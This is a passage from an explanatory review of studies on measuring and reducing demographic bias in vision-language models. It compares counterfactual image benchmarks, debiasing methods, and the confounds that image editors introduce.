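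The FairFace test doesn't seem to have favoured CMSC's concepts. Its labels came from SocialCounterfactuals, so the questions were about occupations. Cheng and colleagues mention the source of the labels only in the first version of their paper, but the models' scores before training are identical in the conference version, which suggests that the test stayed the same. LLaVA-7B therefore showed less bias about occupations after training on personality, responsibility and education than after training on occupations, which is the best evidence for the claim.

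The results on the two synthetic test sets also favour CMSC, because training on CMSC carried over to occupations much better than training on occupations carried over to CMSC. On SocialCounterfactuals, LLaVA-7B's MinSkew went from −2.06 to −0.27 after training on occupations, and to −0.47 after training on CMSC. On CMSC's test images, it went from −1.62 to −0.71 after training on CMSC, but only to −1.60 after training on occupations. However, both kinds of training lowered MaxSkew on CMSC's images equally, from 1.48 to 0.81.

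### From one kind of concept to another

Cheng and colleagues also trained each model on one of three groups of concepts and tested it on all three. The table shows MaxSkew, where lower is better.

| Model and training | Personality | Responsibility | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, before training | 2.50 | 2.22 | 3.98 |
| Trained on personality | 1.67 | 2.20 | 3.18 |
| Trained on responsibility | 1.74 | 1.44 | 2.77 |
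| Trained on education | 1.78 | 1.57 | 2.44 |
| Qwen-VL, before training | 2.58 | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| Trained on personality | 1.25 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Trained on responsibility | 1.90 | 0.12 | 2.39 |
| Trained on education | 1.68 | 0.22 | 2.35 |

Training on one group of concepts lowered MaxSkew on the other two in every case, including for LLaVA-13B and Bunny-8B, which appear only in the supplement. Some of the drops were tiny, such as from 2.22 to 2.20 for LLaVA-7B on responsibility after training on personality. The exact values are less reliable than the pattern, because several scores are higher than the published formula seems to allow.

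For the two models in the table, the score for each group of concepts improved most when the model trained on that group. This doesn't always hold for the other two models. LLaVA-13B's personality score fell from 0.68 to 0.56 after training on personality, but fell further, to 0.34, after training on responsibility.

If training on pictures of people at work also makes a model fairer about personality, a training set can reduce bias without covering every stereotype. A test set still needs to cover many concepts to show whether this transfer has happened.

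Qwen-VL's education score is the clearest failure. It fell only from 2.41 to 2.35 after training on education, the same score as after training on personality, so covering the right concept wasn't enough. A different training method, described below, lowered the score to 0.24 with the same education images, which shows that training could reduce the bias.

### Number of concepts or number of images?

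In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues also used FairFace to test the models trained on a single group, which allows a closer check. The table shows MinSkew without its minus sign, so lower is better. The image counts are based on the assumption that CMSC's concepts are about equally common.

| Training data | Concept labels | Images | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Qwen-VL | Bunny-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
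| None | – | – | 2.88 | 3.36 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| Personality | 5 | 13,000 | 1.19 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 1.13 |
| Responsibility | 6 | 16,000 | 1.98 | 1.39 | 3.47 | 1.13 |
| Education | 7 | 19,000 | 1.42 | 3.43 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| All of CMSC | 18 | 48,000 | 1.02 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | up to 158 | 137,000 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.10 |

Training on all of CMSC gave better results than training on any single group for all four models. This could be because the full dataset covers more social concepts or because it has about three times as many images as each group.

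The number of concepts covered doesn't easily explain the results for single concept groups. Training on five personality concepts gave LLaVA-7B most of the benefit of the full dataset, and worked better than training on SocialCounterfactuals, which has ten times as many images. The same five concepts barely helped LLaVA-13B and nearly doubled Qwen-VL's score. Because results vary this much between models and no training runs were repeated, a difference of a few tenths between two datasets could be noise.

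MinSkew may add to the noise, because it depends heavily on labels a model rarely uses. If a model labels only 20 faces "zoologist", the Skew for Latino people is about −1.05 when one of those faces is Latino and −0.36 when two are.

CMSC and SocialCounterfactuals differ in more than their concepts. CMSC's images come from a newer generator, and its labels form much shorter lists of possible answers. The biggest problem is probably that the datasets cover social attributes differently. CMSC's race groups match FairFace's, while SocialCounterfactuals combines East and Southeast Asian people and specifies age in less than a fifth of its images. If a model's worst bias on FairFace was about age, training on SocialCounterfactuals could do little to remove it, however many concepts the dataset had.

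Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Howard and colleagues varied the number of concepts while keeping the number of images fixed. An easy first step would be to train on 13,000 images spread across all 18 concepts and compare the results with those for personality alone. If covering more concepts helps, the mixed set should give better results on most models.

A proper experiment would use one generator, one set of groups and one question format throughout. With 28 groups and 50,400 images, a team could make 1,800 images per group for one concept, 300 for each of six concepts or 100 for each of 18. The team would need to repeat each condition with different concepts, since the choice of concepts clearly matters, and test every model on concepts absent from all the training sets. It should also compare 18 occupations with 18 concepts of mixed kinds, to separate the effect of the number of labels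 from that of their variety. Cheng and colleagues needed about 18 GPU-hours for each training run, so 20 runs on one model would take around 360, though making the images would probably be harder.

### Training against the stereotype

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every picture equal weight. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is too weak a correction for a model that already has a strong bias. Their method, counter-stereotype debiasing, instead emphasises the cases the model neglects, such as male nurses.

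The first is to change how often each picture appears. Before each pass through the data, they look up the Skew of each group the pictured person belongs to, for the concept shown, and take the most extreme value. If the model overuses "nurse" for women, some pictures of female nurses are left out. If a group gets the label twice as often as it should, each of its pictures has a 41% chance of being left out. Pictures from groups that get the label too rarely always stay in, and some appear twice.

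The second is to change how much the model learns from each picture:

rescaled loss = e^(−Skew) × ordinary loss

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Because Skew is a logarithm, the multiplier is the group's expected share divided by its actual share. For example, a picture from a group with half its expected share counts double.

The table shows MinSkew on FairFace, again without the minus sign.

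| Training | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Qwen-VL | Bunny-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMSC, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.02 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| CMSC, resampling only | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CMSC, rescaled loss only | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| CMSC, both | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, both | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.07 |

Each part helped on its own, but the benefits overlap. For Qwen-VL, either part alone gave nearly the full improvement. Some improvement in Skew is unsurprising, because Skew also guides the training.

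For three of the four models, counter-stereotype training on occupations alone did better than ordinary training on all of CMSC. The training method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the range of concepts. CMSC has no advantage for LLaVA-7B, which scored −0.8622 with both datasets. Two different training sets are unlikely to produce scores that match to four decimal places, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

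The method had little effect on general ability. Across three general tests of answering questions about images, no model lost more than about half a point, and Qwen-VL gained 1.45 points on one of them. This depended on a low learning rate. When Cheng and colleagues raised Bunny's learning rate fiftyfold, its MinSkew on FairFace improved from −1.07 to −0.86, but its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, fell from 65.20% to 41.06%. The gain in MinSkew was twice as large as the gap between the two datasets under ordinary training (1.10 against 1.00). To compare datasets fairly, researchers would therefore need to tune the learning rate for each one and hold general accuracy equal.

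### Reducing bias without pictures of the concepts

Training can also cover many concepts by naming them in the question. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) used real photographs of people, excluding those in which another model could recognise a job. It trained five models to give "yes" and "no" equal probability when asked whether the person shown had a certain personality trait, skill or occupation. Half of the traits, skills and occupations were used for training and the other half for testing.

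The table shows the average share of held-out concepts for which the models treated men and women significantly differently. LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model instead of the model itself. MMBench is a general multiple-choice test about images.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86% | 48% | 56% | 60% |
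| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | 45% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | 54% |

Bias fell for all three kinds of concept, although none of the pictures was designed to show one. But full fine-tuning lowered the MMBench score by a quarter, a much larger drop than Cheng and colleagues reported, and made one of the five models more biased. The training target is also questionable. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability for every face shows no gap between men and women, but "unsure" was also an option and would be a better answer.

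A newer method avoids retraining the model. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, argue that training on counterfactual images takes too much data and computing power. They used 1,000 photographs per group, without concept labels, to find how a model internally represents differences in race or gender. When the model answers a question about a picture, their method shifts the model's internal representation of the person towards each of the other groups and combines the resulting predictions.

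Race bias fell by 48% on average across three models and three kinds of concept: occupations, personality traits and descriptions such as "terrorist". This figure and the 64% for CMSC come from different measures, so they can't be compared. MMBench scores fell by just under one point on average.

The method needed only 4,000 photographs for four race groups, not many more than the 3,000 that Cheng and colleagues considered too few for fine-tuning. But it still depended partly on the concepts tested, because Xiao and colleagues used a tenth of each bias test to choose how strongly to shift the representation. A company using the method on new kinds of question would have to choose that strength without knowing which stereotypes its users' questions might bring out.

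## Whether matched images differ only in the person's group

Every counterfactual set depends on the assumption that its pictures differ only in the person's group. If something else changed too, the test adds the two effects together:

measured gap = effect of the group + effect of whatever changed along with it

Adding more images can't separate a model's bias from differences introduced by the image editor. Suppose an editor makes women smile in 60% of pictures and men in 30%, and a smile makes a model 20 points more likely to call someone pleasant. A model with no gender bias will then show a gap of six points. With 100 matched pairs, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the gap might be dismissed as chance. With 10,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 0.65 points, and the gap looks like firm evidence of bias. Covering more social concepts doesn't help either, since the same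 editor makes those pictures too.

### How far the scene can move a score

In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning that differences in setting can show up as gender bias. They studied MS-COCO, in which men are over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens and bathrooms. They replaced words such as "man" and "his" with neutral ones, then searched the captions with a program that only compared words and so had no information about gender. On a gender-balanced selection, its average MaxSkew for the top 25 results was still 0.25, compared with 0.24 for CLIP and 0.14 for a random search. The program matched captions about skateboarding with other captions about skateboarding, most of which describe men.

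To break this link, Smith and colleagues cut out the rectangle around a person in each photograph, used InstructPix2Pix to make male and female versions, and pasted them back into the scene. They accepted an edit if, among the pictures closest to it in CLIP's embedding space, enough were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. Of 11,541 photographs, 3,973 had at least one acceptable version of each gender, which gave 7,946 images.

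Five encoders scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on the original photographs, and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the edited pairs. Smith and colleagues conclude that reported gender bias comes largely from scenes and other associations rather than from gender itself. That seems too strong, because a search that ignored the person would return both versions of each scene together and score only about 0.04. The encoders must therefore have responded to something about the edited people. This may have been their gender or the editor's exaggerations, such as the pink clothes and beards that Smith and colleagues warn about.

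In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, presented at the same 2025 conference as CMSC, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues measured how much such features affect newer models. They used four collections of real photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. First they trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from colour, objects or background alone. The colour classifier received the picture reduced to eight by eight pixels, the object classifier received a list of what was in the picture, and the background classifier received the picture with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right half the time.

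| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56% | 51% | 76% | 61% |
| FACET | 57% | 50% | 71% | 62% |
| MIAP | 58% | 52% | 73% | 58% |
| PHASE | 68% | 60% | 81% | 66% |

Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs at three strengths by shifting the hue, changing the brightness, blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurring the background. In a separate study, people could still recognise the person's gender.

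Six text-generating models answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?", and their bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For five encoders, the score was MaxSkew over the top 1,000 results. The table shows how much the weakest alteration changed the scores, as a percentage of the original score. The medians are calculated from the published results for each model and benchmark.

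| Alteration | Models that reply in words: median | Largest | Encoders: median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 3% | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Brightness | 2% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 19% | 49% | 13% | 22% |
| Background slightly blurred | 20% | 175% | 13% | 43% |

Stronger alterations to the images changed some bias scores by as much as 203% for generative models and 51% for encoders. They also changed how the models ranked. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased. After a slight blur, the encoder SigLIP returned only one of its original top ten pictures for "A photo of an unkind person".

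The medians are a safer guide than the largest percentages, which partly reflect small starting values. Hirota and colleagues left out gaps of less than half a percentage point, but a gap of 0.6 points that moves by one point still counts as a 167% change. The measure also ignores direction, so a large change could mean the gap grew or reversed. Larger alterations also don't always have larger effects. For Qwen2-VL on FACET, blacking out 10%, 20% and 30% of objects moved the score by 41%, 2% and 69%, which looks a lot like noise.

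It is also unclear how much of the original gap came from the scene. Blacking out objects makes a picture look strange, and a model may answer differently for that reason alone. If the link with gender is responsible, features that reveal gender more clearly should move the scores further. They tend to, but the correlation is only 0.31 for models that reply in words and 0.54 for encoders. Better evidence comes from PHASE, the only benchmark in which lighting clearly reveals gender. A strong change in brightness moved one encoder's score by 13% on PHASE, while no encoder's score moved by more than 3% on the other three benchmarks.

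Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such features, so they recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to these alterations. In their example, a gap of 0.05 that moves by 10% is more trustworthy than a gap of 0.03 that moves by 50%. They also suggest a combined score:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × sensitivity)

With α set to 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the formula still ranks the less stable model higher. Its ranking matches the example only if α is greater than 2.

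A properly matched set should avoid most of this problem, because both versions of a picture have the same background. But Hirota and colleagues chose not to alter their photographs with generative models, because the models can add their own biases.

### When the generator changes more than the caption

Matched images of football players in SocialCounterfactuals can differ in the sport shown as well as the player's race. Howard and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion drew soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern players because "football" means soccer in many of the countries where these groups live. If a model describes a Black player as stronger than an Indian one, it may be reacting to the shoulder pads worn in American football rather than to race.

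Other flaws matter less because they affect every group alike. Howard and colleagues found that most of the programmers they examined wore glasses. If they all do, glasses can't explain a gap between Black and White programmers. Many umpires, security guards and opera singers looked overweight, which is a minor problem when only race and gender vary, but a serious one when the captions call for "skinny" and "obese" versions. Farmers of every race had darker skin than usual, which could blur the differences between the groups. In pictures of barbers and hairdressers, it was often the customer who had the race named in the caption, so the label described the wrong person.

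These faults remain partly because the automatic filters don't test for them. An image of a soccer player passes if CLIP identifies his race and gender and scores the image as similar enough to its caption.

Filtering the image sets with CLIP could make CLIP look fairer on them than it is, but there is little sign that this gave it a large advantage. CLIP was one of the two least biased encoders in the tests by Howard and colleagues, but the other was FLAVA, which was not used in the filtering. On the edited pairs by Smith and colleagues, which were also filtered with CLIP, CLIP scored 0.23 and two versions of OpenCLIP scored 0.23 and 0.24.

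Filtering changes which people remain in the dataset. CLIP recognised the intended gender in 83.9% of Smith and colleagues' edits before filtering and 95.5% afterwards, compared with 93.6% of the original photographs. The people who remain therefore look slightly more typical of their gender to CLIP than the people in the original photographs do. Testing a model on these edits will reveal little about how it treats someone whose gender is less obvious.

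GeoBiaset has a similar overlap, since Qwen3-VL screened the pictures and was then tested on them. The screening covered only faults such as duplicated limbs, so the overlap probably matters less here. Researchers could avoid the problem by screening with a model they don't intend to test.

### What editors change without being asked

To check whether editing had left the rest of each photograph unchanged, Niccoli and colleagues compared GeoBiaset's edited pictures with the real originals everywhere except where the new person stood. The typical difference was about a tenth of the full brightness range (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.2 decibels). Structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures, averaged 0.68. The editor had evidently redrawn the background instead of copying it.

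This had little effect on guessing the location. GeoCLIP's accuracy was 0.7 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals when black patches covered the person in the edited picture and the same area in the original, and 1.9 points lower with grey patches.

This is a better test than counting changed pixels because it measures whether the changes affect the model's answers. But these figures are averages over people of all seven races, so they can't show whether the background changes by the same amount for each race, which a comparison between races also requires.

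Clothing is more likely to differ between matched images. Half of GeoBiaset's edits left the clothes unspecified, and Niccoli and colleagues acknowledge that the image-editing model may still have varied them by race. They also didn't hold the person's size or position constant, so people of one race could block more of the view than people of another.

Chen and colleagues edited only faces for FOCUS, which leaves less room for such changes. Their measure of change averaged 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The edits are concentrated on the face, but a face is a small part of most photographs. If a face filled a twentieth of the picture, the changes outside it would total about three times the change inside.

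They also checked whether people's expressions had changed. A model labelled each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and 12.1% of the labels differed from the most common one for that photograph. Leaving out the mismatched faces hardly changed how models ranked the groups when choosing whom to ask for directions (a rank correlation of 0.94), although the groups' win rates moved by about seven percentage points on average. Three labels are too coarse to catch a slightly warmer smile. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the editor made women smile more often than men, which would bias the comparison.

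Changing only the face can also put a woman's face on a man's body. Chen and colleagues therefore split the multiple-choice results by whether the new face matched the gender of the person originally photographed. Men's estimated salaries were 11% higher than women's when the genders matched and 15% higher when they didn't. The gap appears in both sets, which is reassuring. But in the matched set, all the men come from photographs of men and all the women from photographs of women, so clothes and surroundings again differ along with gender.

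A simpler check shows that single answers are unstable. When Chen and colleagues flipped pictures left to right, 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers changed, although a mirror image adds no information about anyone's income. The differences between groups did not change significantly. A different answer for two versions of one photograph is therefore weak evidence of bias, and strong evidence requires a pattern across many photographs.

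### Whether editors work equally well for every group

Unrequested changes are most harmful when they affect some groups more often than others. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They gave three open editors 20 instructions that didn't mention race or skin colour, such as to show the person as a politician or a wheelchair user.

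Across the 5,040 results, the editors lightened the person's skin 72% to 75% of the time for Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of the results for Indian people and 1% for White people.

These figures come from two vision-language models, and human raters saw a weaker effect. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin, the models' scores for the FLUX.2 editor's results averaged 3.64, while people's scores for the same pictures averaged 3.22. People still found significant differences between races. There are only 12 portraits for each race, so the exact percentages could easily change with other faces.

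Niccoli and colleagues used a smaller version of FLUX.2 for GeoBiaset. If that version lightens skin in the same way, the Black and Indian people in GeoBiaset may look less distinct than their labels suggest, and the benchmark would tend to understate the effect of race.

Describing a person's features in the instruction might help. Seo and colleagues report that this reduced FLUX.2's unwanted race changes, mostly for Black and Indian people. The size of the benefit is doubtful, though, because the reported reductions average 0.87 points across the seven races, while the editor's average score started only 0.62 points above the minimum.

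Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. They used six editing models to change the hair, accessories or head position of celebrities, and evaluated about a million pictures. Most of the models made the requested changes about equally well for men and women, and for people with light and dark skin.

The groups differed more in unrequested changes, such as a new hair colour when the instruction was only to change the haircut. Nano Banana, a predecessor of the editor behind FOCUS, made about 32 such changes per 100 hair instructions for dark-skinned men. The next-highest rate was about 15, for dark-skinned women. Most editors also made more unrequested changes to older faces than to younger ones.

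Some of this gap may come from how Nair and colleagues counted the changes. They used a model that agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. The model could also misread men's beards and moustaches. The photographs of dark-skinned men show only 16 different people.

Neither study tested edits to a person's race, so neither shows how often the FOCUS edits went wrong for each group. They do show why one overall figure isn't enough. FOCUS's labels are highly accurate, but that would be less reassuring if the errors fell mainly on one group. In SocialCounterfactuals, for example, the generator failed far more often when drawing Middle Eastern women than when drawing other women.

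### FOCUS against uncontrolled photographs

If clothes and backgrounds explain part of the bias measured with ordinary photographs, matched pictures should show smaller gaps. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiple-choice answers on FOCUS and on VisBias, a 2025 benchmark of real photographs taken in uncontrolled settings. The table shows how far each group's answers diverged from the overall distribution, apparently in hundredths.

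| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On salary, every group's divergence was smaller on FOCUS, which fits the idea that the setting contributes much of the gap in ordinary photographs. But on education, the divergence was larger on FOCUS for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so an uncontrolled background can evidently hide a difference as well as create one.

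The comparison can't show how much of the fall comes from matching, because the two benchmarks contain different photographs and perhaps a different mix of jobs. Small groups also tend to have higher divergences by chance. The smaller of two groups always lies further from their combined average, so the figure for men in VisBias may be higher than the figure for women partly because fewer of the answers were about men.

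The framing of the pictures could also matter. When Chen and colleagues cropped the FOCUS photographs more tightly, the divergences generally changed by up to 0.03. They consider this small, but the fall from 7.5 to 4.2 for women is also about 0.03 on that scale.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by editing each face in the VisBias photographs to represent every group, then comparing Gemini's answers on the original and edited collections. The jobs, rooms and framing would be the same in both, so a fall in divergence would be much better evidence that matching caused it. They would also need to repeat this with other models, since the existing comparison covers only one.

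### Can race change by itself?

All these checks assume that an editor could, in principle, change a person's race and nothing else. A deeper objection is that this makes no sense, because race involves not just how a face looks but also how people dress and wear their hair, where they live and how others treat them. On this view, an edited photograph of a White lawyer shows a Black face with a White man's suit, office and perhaps haircut, rather than the same lawyer as a Black man.

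Keeping those things fixed can hide bias. Suppose a hiring model marks down applicants with braids. FOCUS mostly keeps the original hair, so few if any of its pictures would show braids, and the model could appear fair. Hirota and colleagues describe a related danger, over-adjustment, in which removing every feature linked to a group also removes real information. Seo and colleagues deliberately left clothing and background unmatched across their portraits, arguing that both vary with demographics in real photographs, so matching them would itself be a confound.

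The GeoBiaset results give the objection some support. Dressing people in clothes associated with their race lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy by a further 10.6 points for East Asian people and 9.0 points for Southeast Asian people. Only about half of the accuracy lost when a person was visible came from the face, so a test limited to faces would have missed the rest.

The categories are also a problem. Latino people vary in appearance, so an edited image of a "Latino male" can show only one version. Using another model to check that the image matches the label then favours the most stereotypical version. Smith and colleagues raise a similar concern that generated images may reduce gender to a few exaggerated signs.

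One reply is that a narrow test can still show whether changing the face changes a model's output. If a model suggests a lower salary when only the face has changed, the suit and the office can't be the reason. An employer should be concerned about that even if the edit doesn't capture everything that race involves. Chen and colleagues claim little more than this, presenting their results as differences under one face-editing procedure and accepting that the edits may also change things such as perceived age.

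This reply is more convincing when a test finds bias than when it doesn't. A model that treats ten edited faces alike might still react to a headscarf, a hairstyle or a neighbourhood. A result of "no bias detected" on FOCUS should therefore mean only that the model didn't respond measurably to the edited faces in these photographs.

Researchers can also widen the test in stages, changing the face first, then the hair and then the clothes, and report the gap at each stage. They would still have to decide which differences a model should ignore, which depends on the model's task. For example, a Nigerian robe may help a model work out where a photograph was taken, but it should not lead a model to suggest a lower salary for the person wearing it.
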